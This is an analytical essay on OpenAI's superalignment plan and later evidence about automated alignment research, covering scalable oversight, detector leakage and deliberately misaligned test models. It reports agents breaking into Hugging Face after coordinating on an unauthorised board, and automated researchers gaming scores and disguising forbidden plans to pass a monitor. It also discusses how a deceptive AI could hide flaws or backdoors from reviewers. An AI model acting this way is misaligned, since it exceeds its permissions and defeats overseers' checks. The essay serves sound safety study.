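Leike had better arguments than inevitability. He told Filan that the capabilities community was already much larger than the alignment community, so alignment would gain more if both benefited equally from automation. Whether this is true depends on what "equally" means. In his essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that there were 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 machine-learning researchers. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities research is still more than 300 times as large as alignment research. If each side instead gets 100,000 automated researchers, capabilities research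 is only about twice as large. But somebody would have to give alignment that much compute, and OpenAI reportedly refused even the smaller amounts that Leike's team requested.

Leike also pointed out that a new discovery does not immediately produce a more capable model. Large training runs take months, and in the meantime people can use the existing system for alignment. He also thought capabilities had historically depended more on compute than on research. In his essay, he cited trends in which the compute used in AI doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency gains from research doubled only every 16 months. Over a year, that is roughly an elevenfold increase from compute and 1.7-fold from research. On those figures, automating research would matter less for capabilities than one might expect. Leike put little weight on this argument, since the trend might not continue and somebody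 could discover a much better design for AI models. Mowshowitz thought it had some value but agreed that relying on it would be unwise.

Simeon, a poster on X, expected automation to favour capabilities for a different reason. After about ten years of work, people still had no idea how to solve alignment, so he thought it probably required a very high level of intelligence. Capabilities research was advancing quickly and evidently did not. AI assistants could therefore speed it up long before they could help with the hardest parts of alignment. In his view, everyone on Earth would have to refrain from using them for capabilities research until AI reached the level of the mathematician John von Neumann.

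Mowshowitz did not accept this, partly because he doubted that a lack of intelligence was holding alignment back. He granted that an undirected search would find more ways to improve capabilities than alignment, but Leike's team would be deliberately looking for alignment. That answers Simeon as far as the team is concerned, but it does not address his point about restraint, because the team could not control what other people did with similar systems. Mowshowitz warned that if OpenAI released a human-level alignment researcher to the public, it would also be releasing a human-level capabilities researcher. He assumed the company would realise this and hold it back, if only for commercial reasons. A commenter on his article was more worried about proliferation, and thought that a company able to build a specialised AGI for alignment research would presumably find it very easy to build and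 sell AGIs for everything else.

### The research intern and the Hugging Face break-in

Three years later, automated research was happening without Leike's team. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

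If OpenAI's claim is accurate, it supports Leike's view that models pass through the human range gradually and can be useful along the way. It is now harder to argue that any AI that helps with research must already be a full AGI. But the intern is a long way from the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI proposed in 2023. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The claim is also not evidence that the intern is aligned, or that it can make the difficult judgements about what to study that Leike most wanted to automate. Ladish can fairly point out that OpenAI is using this kind of system to accelerate AI research.

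Two months before that announcement, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

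This weakens the hope that many copies would be safe because they could not communicate. It also weakens the argument that copies would have trouble coordinating, although organising a break-in is different from keeping up a consistent lie to one's overseers. It bears on Wiblin's question about which abilities would come first, because OpenAI's agents could break into another company's systems before OpenAI said it had even a research intern. That does not prove that the hacking ability developed first, since a company can announce an ability long after its models acquire it. Nor does it show that the agents could have copied their own weights and survived outside OpenAI.

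The incident is weaker evidence about the agents' goals. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, which is different from trying to seize power. The agents were not doing alignment research, so the attack doesn't show whether they would have sabotaged such research.

No one seriously disputed the original argument's premise that an automated researcher must be aligned before it is trusted. Whether it would have to be an AGI now depends on how much of the work it must do. An intern-level system evidently need not be one, but a system that can handle 99 percent of alignment research, including choosing what to study, probably would be. The main disagreement is still over Leike's claim that such a system would be much easier to align than a superintelligence. He may be right about a single copy working on small tasks under close supervision,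 but his plan needed a great many copies, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that developers can infer how a large group will behave from tests on one.

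## Can people check alignment research done by an AI?

Leike wanted people to judge each of an automated researcher's ideas, with AI help, and throw out whatever they could not properly evaluate. The plan therefore works only if judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. If it is, a few hundred people can supervise far more research than they could do themselves. Otherwise, they must either redo the work or accept results they do not understand.

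### Why Leike thought checking would be easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that the principle "evaluation is easier than generation" holds in many fields. His most rigorous example came from computer science. Anyone can check a completed sudoku quickly, however long it took to fill in. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, the conjecture that many formal problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

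Leike's other examples were looser. Football fans who could never play professionally can see which side is winning, and shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike argued that if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

The example closest to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). Review committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94 percent of the time on accepting the highest-rated ones. He found this remarkable because authors had put in about eighty times as much work as reviewers.

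Leike also gave exceptions to the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers can't test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and many supplements don't work as advertised. He accepted that his supporting examples did not prove the principle for alignment research, but he thought they were strong evidence for it.

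### Where checking fails

Mowshowitz was not convinced that checking research is easier than doing it. He argued that P ≠ NP is about precisely specified problems with solutions that either work or don't, and that alignment research seldom involves such problems. In chess, judging a position well is very nearly the same skill as playing well. It is easier to grow an apple than to find out what eating it does to your health, and he asked whether it was easier to build Twitter or to evaluate its effects on society.

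Leike replied under the article that it can be hard to say who is ahead in chess but very easy to say who has won. An easily judged outcome helps only if people can safely wait for it. The decisive test of a method for aligning superintelligence is to build a superintelligence, and by then it may be too late to correct a bad evaluation.

As for peer review, Mowshowitz called 77 percent agreement "actually pretty terrible". Suppose every paper has a correct verdict and each committee independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two committees disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

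2e(1 − e) = 0.23

This gives e ≈ 0.13, so each committee misjudges roughly one paper in eight on a yes-or-no question. Some of the agreement could be luck. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them. The calculation also assumes the committees make their mistakes independently. If both miss the same flaw, they agree and are both wrong, and we cannot tell from the agreement rate how often this happens.

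Mowshowitz thought the comparison of hours was misleading too. Someone might spend 20 hours painting a house and 20 seconds deciding whether the colour is good, but hardly any of the 20 hours went into choosing the colour. Most of the 1,000 hours behind a paper similarly go on operations, paperwork and writing up, so they are a poor measure of how hard it was to have the idea.

Mowshowitz's most important objection was that a deceptive AI would act where its work is hardest to evaluate, so the average difficulty of checking is the wrong measure, even if 90 or 99 percent of evaluations are easy. Suppose reviewers catch 99 percent of flaws in the easiest nine-tenths of the work and 20 percent in the rest. They would catch about 91 percent of flaws scattered at random, but only 20 percent if the AI put them all in the hardest tenth. Mowshowitz accused Leike of "exactly the opposite of security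 mindset". Security mindset is the habit of assuming that a system will fail in unforeseen ways and designing for that.

This was a little harsh, because Leike had raised the problem himself. He warned in his essay that work designed to fool an evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, someone can plant a back door in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick would miss it in code written by a malicious AI. Leike also conceded that when code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. But he presented these as caveats to an optimistic argument, while Mowshowitz thought they were the cases that mattered.

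Checking can fail even if the AI isn't malicious. In a discussion of an earlier post by Leike, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that choosing strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer automatically rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Someone replied that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be.

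Leike argued that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers are in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else and every company would have to find its own solution. One commenter in a forum discussion of this argument suggested that people could still rely on researchers with a record of good proposals on other problems. The commenter added that reviewers might be better at judging proposals from people trying to solve alignment than proposals from a somewhat superhuman model trying to get the highest score. The second point seems right. Human researchers also want approval, but they have not been trained with rewards only for getting it.

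### Using AI to check AI

Leike hoped that scalable oversight would help with the harder cases. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. Developers train a new model to produce the combined answer by itself, then use copies of it as assistants on harder questions. Recursive reward modeling is the method closest to Leike's plan. Developers train an AI on human judgements, use it to help people judge harder work, train the next AI on those assisted judgements, and repeat.

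Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked Leike there whether OpenAI was still pursuing debate and amplification. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Dai said that interest in these ideas outside OpenAI seemed to have waned over the previous three years. He suspected the reason was the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and an honest opponent may be unable to find the mistake despite having good reason to think the conclusion is false.

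Leike's essay gives the example of a dishonest debater who claims that a very large number is prime. An honest opponent can know that this is false, because a quick statistical test can reveal that a number is not prime without finding a number that divides it. But to refute the claim directly, the opponent would have to produce a divisor, which could take impossibly long.

Leike did not think this example was a serious obstacle, because the honest debater could explain how the test works and the judge could accept the result as evidence. He was more concerned about a model with a reliable intuition that it cannot explain. If it wrote code that depended on the intuition, people would have to throw the code away, whether the model was honest or trying to sneak in a bug. They might then have to use slower code or do the job themselves. Leike thought alignment researchers could manage with these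 alternatives, although he admitted the burden might be substantial.

He told Dai that he expected scalable oversight to do a lot of the "heavy lifting" in aligning a roughly human-level researcher, but not all of it. He had never seen good reason to believe that any of the three methods would scale indefinitely, but he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle to automating alignment research for a while. Christiano broadly agreed. He doubted that debate or amplification could scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on, but he saw little sign yet of a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. Mowshowitz thought this helped explain why OpenAI was aiming for human level, since the methods might work at that level even if they failed above it.

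Christiano also pointed out that Leike's approach depends on claims about offence and defence between teams of weaker agents and stronger ones. Dai asked Leike what this meant and was told that the question is whether a smart AI could get malicious code past a motivated human supervisor who has a similarly smart AI to help. Leike's examples from football and phones provide almost no evidence about that, because neither the players nor the phones are trying to deceive the person judging them.

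Dai had doubts about the human part of these methods too. Amplification aims, roughly, for the answer a person would reach if they could consult unlimited copies of themselves. Dai noted that people are overconfident about almost everything, including morality, and asked Christiano why their reasoning would be a good target for an AI to approximate. Dai also asked him whether the companies should bear the burden of proof.

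Leike had partly answered this in his essay, writing that the burden of proof is always on showing that "a new system is sufficiently aligned". That rule applies to each system once a company has built it, whereas Dai was asking what a company should have to show before it starts. The difference matters because Leike's rule protects people only if they can judge the evidence of alignment correctly, and whether they could do so was in dispute.

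### Judging the plan or the result

Christiano's main technical disagreement with Leike was about what overseers should judge. Overseers can read what an AI proposes to do and approve it only if it looks sound, which Christiano called process-based supervision, or they can let the AI act and reward it if the results are good.

If overseers approve only what they understand, they can't benefit from what the AI alone knows about the consequences. A rival who judges by results may get a more capable system. But an AI rewarded for results could get the highest reward by taking control of whatever records them. If developers asked it to raise a model's safety score, for example, it could make the model safer or tamper with the scoring program, and someone who looked only at the score could not tell which it had done.

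Christiano saw no easy solution. If careful supervision makes an AI much less useful, he argued, that suggests the AI understands things about the world that its overseers do not, which raises the risk that it is only pretending to be aligned. But he did not think either problem was severe in 2023. He found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before a takeover became a significant risk. After that, they would need something else, such as a conceptual breakthrough.

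Mowshowitz shared Christiano's fear of judging by results and was less hopeful about the research. He doubted that reviewers would learn much from running a program, since a malicious component could lie dormant until some condition was met. He took some comfort in the fact that organisations already make very capable employees work within what their supervisors can follow. He guessed that this prevents many of those employees from producing most of what they could, and people often decide that the alternative is worse.

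### Can testing teach a model to hide?

Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI's tests could backfire, because a developer who searches for bad behaviour and trains it away also selects for bad behaviour that the search cannot detect. The more precisely the developer responds to each discovery, the more the model learns about how to get around the tests. He expected AI monitors to become superhuman at recognising problems like earlier ones but to remain worse than people at noticing new kinds.

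Leike answered in the comments that this depends on how much selection pressure developers apply. He gave the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For years, researchers have chosen image-recognition models by their results on the same test images. This has measurably distorted the results, but the test is still useful.

He agreed that a team could go wrong by training a new model every day and keeping whichever settings the interpretability researchers seemed to like, because this would leak a lot of information about their tools into the training process. He thought very little would leak if the team instead used a bad result to find the cause of the problem. He calculated that a team limited to submitting one model a week would leak "at most 1 bit / week".

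A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the calculation works if the researchers reply only "pass" or "fail". A year of weekly replies would then reveal at most 52 bits, about as much as seven characters of plain text, which is too little to reconstruct a sophisticated detection tool.

However, a team can select a bad model without learning how the detector works. Suppose each training run has a 5 percent chance of producing an aligned model, a 5 percent chance of a misaligned one that the detector misses, and a 90 percent chance of one that it catches. A team that retrains until a model passes will need ten runs on average. This will leak only about ten bits of information about the detector, yet half the time the team will end up with a misaligned model. Leike's advice to look for the cause of each failure is therefore more important than his limit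 on the number of bits. It is also harder to follow when a company is in a hurry, because retraining is quicker than understanding what went wrong.

### Models built to misbehave

Nobody knows how many misaligned models a detector misses. One way to find out is to train some misaligned models on purpose, as OpenAI proposed, and count how many the detector catches.

One supporter on LessWrong gave two examples of models that would be misaligned in the relevant sense. The first obeys a simulated person throughout its training, then overpowers that person at the first opportunity. The second has one goal, is trained for a different one, and returns to its original goal once training appears to be over. A model that writes test phishing emails when researchers ask for them wouldn't count, the supporter said, because it is doing what they want.

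The supporter thought the risks were small and called the cost-benefit analysis "a slam dunk". On this account, the most coherent case against the experiments requires believing both that misalignment is unlikely to appear unless someone creates it and that a small amount of it in a laboratory could cause a global catastrophe. Few people believe both, and a more realistic opponent might simply think that such experiments are very unlikely to help.

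Another supporter noted that the planted behaviour can be harmless. For example, researchers might train an AI to hide a bug that deletes one particular file in certain circumstances, then see whether their oversight detects it. One supporter, however, would not deliberately train a sadistic AI to test defences against it, because such an AI would be unlikely to appear by default and the experiment itself would create most of the danger.

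The opponents' fear that a misaligned model would escape looks more reasonable since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This is a good argument for planting harmless bugs instead of dangerous goals, and for much better containment.

Mowshowitz doubted that the tests could prove much, because developers need to catch misalignment they did not design, in forms they did not anticipate, perhaps in a system smarter than the one supervising it. They could easily fool themselves by catching only what they had planted. Leike asked whether Mowshowitz would at least agree that AI should have an advantage at detecting problems it had been trained to plant, and said there should be evidence on this soon. If a detector misses a planted flaw, researchers know not to rely on it, but if it finds the flaw, they still don't know what else it would miss.

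### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers connected with Anthropic, reported a direct test of AI systems doing alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes how they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to retrain smaller models that misbehave. Kirchner was one of the safety researchers who had left OpenAI in 2024.

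They chose ten failures. Four were forms of dishonesty or unreliability: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user). Three were about security and privacy: complying with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing, and revealing personal information. The remaining three were social bias, power seeking, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a proxy for its goal instead of doing what the user wants.

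For each failure, AI agents first surveyed the existing research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each one proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The researchers could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any of the test data.

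The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The automated researchers worked on three to five benchmarks at once. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one more benchmark hidden.

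For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

This bears on the argument about leakage, because the automated researchers got far more feedback than Leike's one bit a week. They received a numerical score for every attempt and made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. Their improvements still carried over to tests they had not seen, which supports Leike's view that a test can remain valid after a good deal of use. But when they worked on only one benchmark, the improvements did not generalise, as Mowshowitz would have predicted.

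Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. They had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and produced 30 between them, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one. The automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, and starting from a human idea did not help them.

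The comparison favoured the automated researchers, which could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150, so luck inflated its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledged both problems, and said that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas. The result shows that AI can search cheaply through many methods, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid people, but not that the AI had better judgement about research.

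In another experiment, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is close to what OpenAI had hoped a weaker AI could do for its successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit score was what Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

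Some of the automated researchers cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, an AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one AI researcher described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the confirmed cases produced a method that the study reported as its best. The true rate could be higher, since the 2.4 percent includes only cases that the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues also noted that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

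### Were these the easy tasks?

Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. They said progress is much harder to judge in scalable oversight and in getting a model to reveal what it knows, and warned that their results might not extend to such work. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

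The study is therefore good evidence for Leike's view where results are easy to check. People had already decided which failures mattered, and the researchers had validated the benchmarks before the AI began. Choosing what to work on is harder to check. Leike wrote in his essay that better choices of project could bring large gains, but that this was probably the part of the work he would least like to give to models unless he was confident they were aligned. In the study, the AI chose what to work on only within a goal that someone had set for it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also stresses that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

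Three months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the harder parts could make the whole approach fail. They used Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success, while a fuzzy task lacks one and experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. The researchers were most worried about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

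One of these is inferring a model's real aims from a test result. Nobody can safely deploy a powerful AI to see whether it turns on people, so researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests. Another is combining many results to judge whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argued that people could get this judgement badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research were not scheming against them.

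Suppose ten papers indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a one-in-five chance that it is false, the chance that they all mislead is one in five. Automated researchers with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and people may not notice which ones. The same problem occurs on a small scale when two NeurIPS committees miss the same flaw.

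Bowkis and colleagues gave other reasons why AI mistakes might be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest, as the commenter on Leike's earlier post had feared. An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an AI testing another model might give a file a name like "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model.

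The four researchers making this argument did not think existing forms of scalable oversight solved the problem. Splitting up a hard judgement helps only if the parts are easier to judge, and somebody still has to combine the answers while allowing for the assumptions those answers share. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, had introduced debate as a safety method in 2018, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to scalable oversight.

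A more optimistic commenter on *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argued that today's models are already "pretty smart and very aligned", and that people can use them to monitor the next generation. If so, each generation could do much of the checking that people find difficult. But this depends on people having judged today's models correctly, and a monitor trained in the same way as a model may miss the same problems. In the Anthropic study, Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed which of its own copies had cheated.

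Bowkis and colleagues suggested experiments that could help. In one, a team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to help find them. This would partly answer the question about offence and defence that Dai had raised with Leike in 2023. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still listed the experiment as research to be done.

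## Was the four-year goal wishful thinking, and what if it is missed?

Even if people could check most of an AI's alignment research, OpenAI might still have misjudged how much there was to do. Oliver Habryka made this his main criticism in the exchange with Alex Lawsen that Mowshowitz reproduced, saying the plan looked little better than hoping the AI would figure it out. OpenAI had listed work that researchers already knew how to describe, such as better training signals and searches for bad behaviour, and seemed to be leaving the parts that still confused everyone to an AI that had not been built.

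He also thought that too much optimism was a much worse mistake than too much pessimism. Overoptimism at OpenAI and companies like it "is one of the primary ways we die", he wrote, whereas he could deal with a lot of overly pessimistic organisations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an aligned superintelligence is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth minus 100. A company should then build one only if the chance of success is above about 99 percent. If the true chance is 90 percent but the company believes it is 99.5, it goes ahead and loses 9.1 on average. If the true chance is 99.5 percent but the company believes it is 90, it holds back and misses an average gain of about 0.5.

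Habryka was addressing this error when he told Lawsen he wanted an admission that success would be extremely hard to recognise. Lawsen had already partly replied by pointing out that OpenAI's three lines of work all seemed worth putting talented people on, and that the company had added a caveat about their not being enough. That is a fair defence of the research agenda, but a team can expect to add new lines of research and still be too confident that it will recognise success.

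### Does a hard problem need an optimist?

The argument about optimism soon turned to Ilya Sutskever. John Trent posted that he had faith in Sutskever's team but saw no reason in advance to think that anyone could solve alignment in the near term. Sherjil Ozair replied that Sutskever believed every problem is solvable. He conceded that Trent was probably right but asked what use that view was. Ozair thought it better to believe wrongly that superalignment was possible in four years than to believe it impossible and not try.

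Mowshowitz answered from experience. He had founded several businesses that would almost certainly fail, and most of them did. He acted much as a deluded founder would have, but without believing anything false. In his view, someone can work as if a problem is solvable while remembering that it may not be. He cited Yudkowsky, who holds that rationality just means winning systematically, so anyone who thinks a hard task requires irrationality has either picked a task that isn't worth doing or misunderstood what is rational.

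Richard Ngo, commenting on LessWrong, called this circular. He argued that if rationality is whatever wins, then Sutskever's approach had worked pretty well for him so far, and perhaps the people who worried about calibrated probabilities were the irrational ones. Ngo thought an optimist like Sutskever was choosing to spend very little time thinking about what happens if the work fails, rather than fooling himself. He compared this to a startup founder, who at the beginning should spend almost no time wondering whether to shut the company down, but plenty on whether to change direction. He expected that Sutskever did think about changing direction.

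The example interested Mowshowitz because his own biggest mistake in founding MetaMed, a medical research company, had been to think too little about whether to close it. He and his colleagues discussed many changes of direction, but he kept the company going when he should have let it fail gracefully. He accepted that Sutskever might leave the question of failure to someone else, as long as Sutskever was aware enough to notice when it mattered.

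The comparison with startups supports Mowshowitz's view more than Ngo's. A founder who never thinks about failure will still learn of it when the money runs out, and the loss falls mostly on people who chose to take the risk. An alignment team has no equivalent signal. Its methods may look fine until someone builds a system they cannot control, and by then the loss falls on everybody. A relentless optimist could still lead such a team if somebody else had the job of declaring failure. In OpenAI's announcement, the closest thing to that check was the team's promise to convince the community of outside researchers.

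### Did everyone know it would fail?

Connor Leahy went much further than Habryka. He called the announcement "misleading marketing" and wrote that the plan was "obviously not going to work", a point he had left unstated because he expected it to be common knowledge. He said that everyone he knew outside the alignment community could see the flaws, as could almost every alignment researcher he knew outside OpenAI and Anthropic. These people had been waiting for OpenAI to change direction, and he thought many would misread the post as saying it had.

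Ngo accused Leahy of using the term so sloppily that he seemed to be scoring rhetorical points. He asked Leahy what odds the median alignment researcher at DeepMind, or at the research group Redwood, would give that the plan would produce a misaligned AGI. Leahy did not give a figure in the exchange as Mowshowitz reproduced it. He later explained that he had meant something more like common sense.

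Ngo had added that most machine-learning researchers did not expect misalignment to be a problem, which Mowshowitz found bizarre. In the LessWrong comments, Ngo said that he had meant an existential problem. He took Leahy's "not going to work" to mean that the plan, if OpenAI relied on it, would very probably end in catastrophe. Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely overall can hardly believe that. Suppose a researcher puts the overall risk from misaligned AI at 5 percent and sees a one-in-four chance that developers will rely on this plan. Then:

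P(catastrophe | plan) ≤ 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20

So this researcher can give the plan at most a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Ngo thought a plan that reduced the risk to 5 or 1 percent would deeply impress Leahy.

Mowshowitz accepted the clarification but objected that someone could expect the plan to fail as written and still think humanity will be fine, because the people involved will notice and try something else. He thought Yann LeCun believed roughly this. This position is coherent and makes Leahy's claim a little less absurd, but the claim still fails. Paul Christiano and Lawsen both understood the plan well and did not think it obviously hopeless, and Leahy had excluded in advance the researchers at the two companies most committed to this kind of approach.

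### Why four years?

Leike explained the deadline when he announced the team on X. He wrote that nobody knew how much time was left and that the technology might develop very quickly over the next few years, so he would "rather have alignment be solved too soon." He called the goal very ambitious and said the team might not succeed, though he was optimistic that it could.

He had therefore worked back from when the world might need a solution, and offered no estimate of how long the research would take. This weakens the charge that the four-year figure was wishful thinking, since a person can aim for a date without expecting to meet it. Mowshowitz liked the attitude. He wrote that if the work took six years, perhaps it would have taken seven without the deadline. That is a good argument for ambitious deadlines in general, but here it works only if the rest of the industry waits, because a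 solution in the sixth year is too late if somebody builds a superintelligence in the fifth.

LeCun, in his comparison to jet engines, and Ajeya Cotra both objected to the idea that anyone could solve alignment once and for all. Cotra contrasted alignment with P versus NP, which a proof would settle permanently. She saw the goal as continuing to avoid catastrophic harm while AI became more powerful, which would take policy as well as engineering. Even a perfectly aligned system could do enormous damage in the hands of its designers or someone who stole it.

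Mowshowitz thought these were good points but was uneasy about the conclusion LeCun drew from them. By his account, LeCun wanted to wait until dangerous systems existed and then refine them. Engineers can improve jet engines this way because a failed engine destroys at most one aircraft and leaves people alive to study the wreckage. Cotra was also less willing than LeCun to wait. She wrote that progress could be "scary fast" and that people might not be able to go step by step, and she was excited about efforts to plan ahead.

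If Cotra is right, the deadline matters less than it appears to, because no event in July 2027 could show that alignment was finished. OpenAI could only have met the deadline by deciding that its work was good enough and persuading other people to agree.

### Failing, and failing without knowing it

In July 2023 traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave the project about a 15 percent chance of success. Mowshowitz called those odds remarkably good and bet against success, which moved the price by a point. He said he would be delighted with a real 15 percent chance if, in the other 85 percent of cases, the project failed gracefully and people learned what does not work. He would even take a 0.1 percent chance of success if, in every other case, everyone knew that the project had failed.

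He feared that the team or OpenAI would mistake failure for success. A company that knows it has not solved alignment has a reason not to build superintelligence, but one that wrongly believes it has will go ahead. He thought OpenAI's plan was especially prone to this because it could appear to work until it was too late.

The market did not separate these outcomes, since it paid out on the team's own verdict. A bet on YES would win in two different situations:

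P(team declares success) = P(solved and declared) + P(not solved but declared)

If the 15 percent consisted of 3 points for real success and 12 for false success, four out of five declarations of success would be wrong, and a rise in the price could be terrible news. This is why Mowshowitz described his bet on NO as largely a bet on the team, particularly on its ability not to fool itself. He also noted that anyone betting on such a market has to ask in which outcomes the winnings would be worth having. A trader who expects a false declaration to kill everyone has little reason to bet on one, so the price may understate that risk.

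Leopold Aschenbrenner had described an outcome between success and failure before he joined the team. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he guessed that this kind of plan would by default leave everyone in a fairly ambiguous situation, unable to be confident that the problem was solved or to prove that it wasn't. Developers would then have to gamble on deployment or block it. He thought the ambiguity itself could be fatal.

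Two later prediction markets resolved to NO early because OpenAI had ended the project, so neither result shows what the plan would have achieved with its promised compute. *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* depended on his verdict, but would resolve to NO if the team dissolved before he thought it had succeeded. It resolved to NO on 20 May, within days of the team's break-up. Mowshowitz had bought some YES in a market on a more modest breakthrough, apparently *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, which had resolved to NO three days earlier.

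A more recent forecast comes from Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions. By June 2026, 218 people had answered its question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, and together they gave a 1 percent chance of an announcement by 30 June 2027. Any announcement would count, even a false one, so the forecasters thought it very unlikely that OpenAI would mistakenly announce success by that date.

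They may be right, but Mowshowitz's fear could still have some basis, because a company can go ahead without announcing anything. In July 2025, traders in a Manifold market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, gave only a 23 percent chance that OpenAI would say after 2027 that it had not solved the problem. Even a remark that it needed a few more years would have counted. The market was small, but the two figures together suggest that forecasters expected OpenAI to let the date pass without saying clearly whether it had succeeded.

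### A promise to stop

To rule this out, Geoffrey Miller demanded that OpenAI abandon capabilities research if the team missed its deadline. Liron Shapira, who had just praised the announcement, wrote that he did not want to be greedy but that this was "the obvious sane thing" for a company that recognised the problem. Later that month, The Information published his opinion piece urging OpenAI to pause.

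On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted OpenAI to stop at once and resume only with alignment methods that AI researchers, safety experts, regulators and the public trusted. The commenter argued that OpenAI had given itself a "get-out-of-jail-free card" by making an AGI-level researcher part of the safety plan, because it could now say that it had to build AGI to protect people from AGI. Another thought the project was worse than doing nothing, because OpenAI's confidence might persuade others that they could safely work on something else, and because the team would absorb talented people who might have tried different ideas elsewhere.

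One commenter in the same discussion defended OpenAI but expected its plan to fail. According to this commenter, the company assumed that if it did not build a safe AGI, reckless developers would eventually build an unsafe one as computing became cheaper. The commenter also doubted that anyone could design a safe AI without testing ideas on increasingly capable systems. Both points are reasons for one company not to stop permanently on its own, but they are much weaker objections to a halt that is temporary or also binds its competitors.

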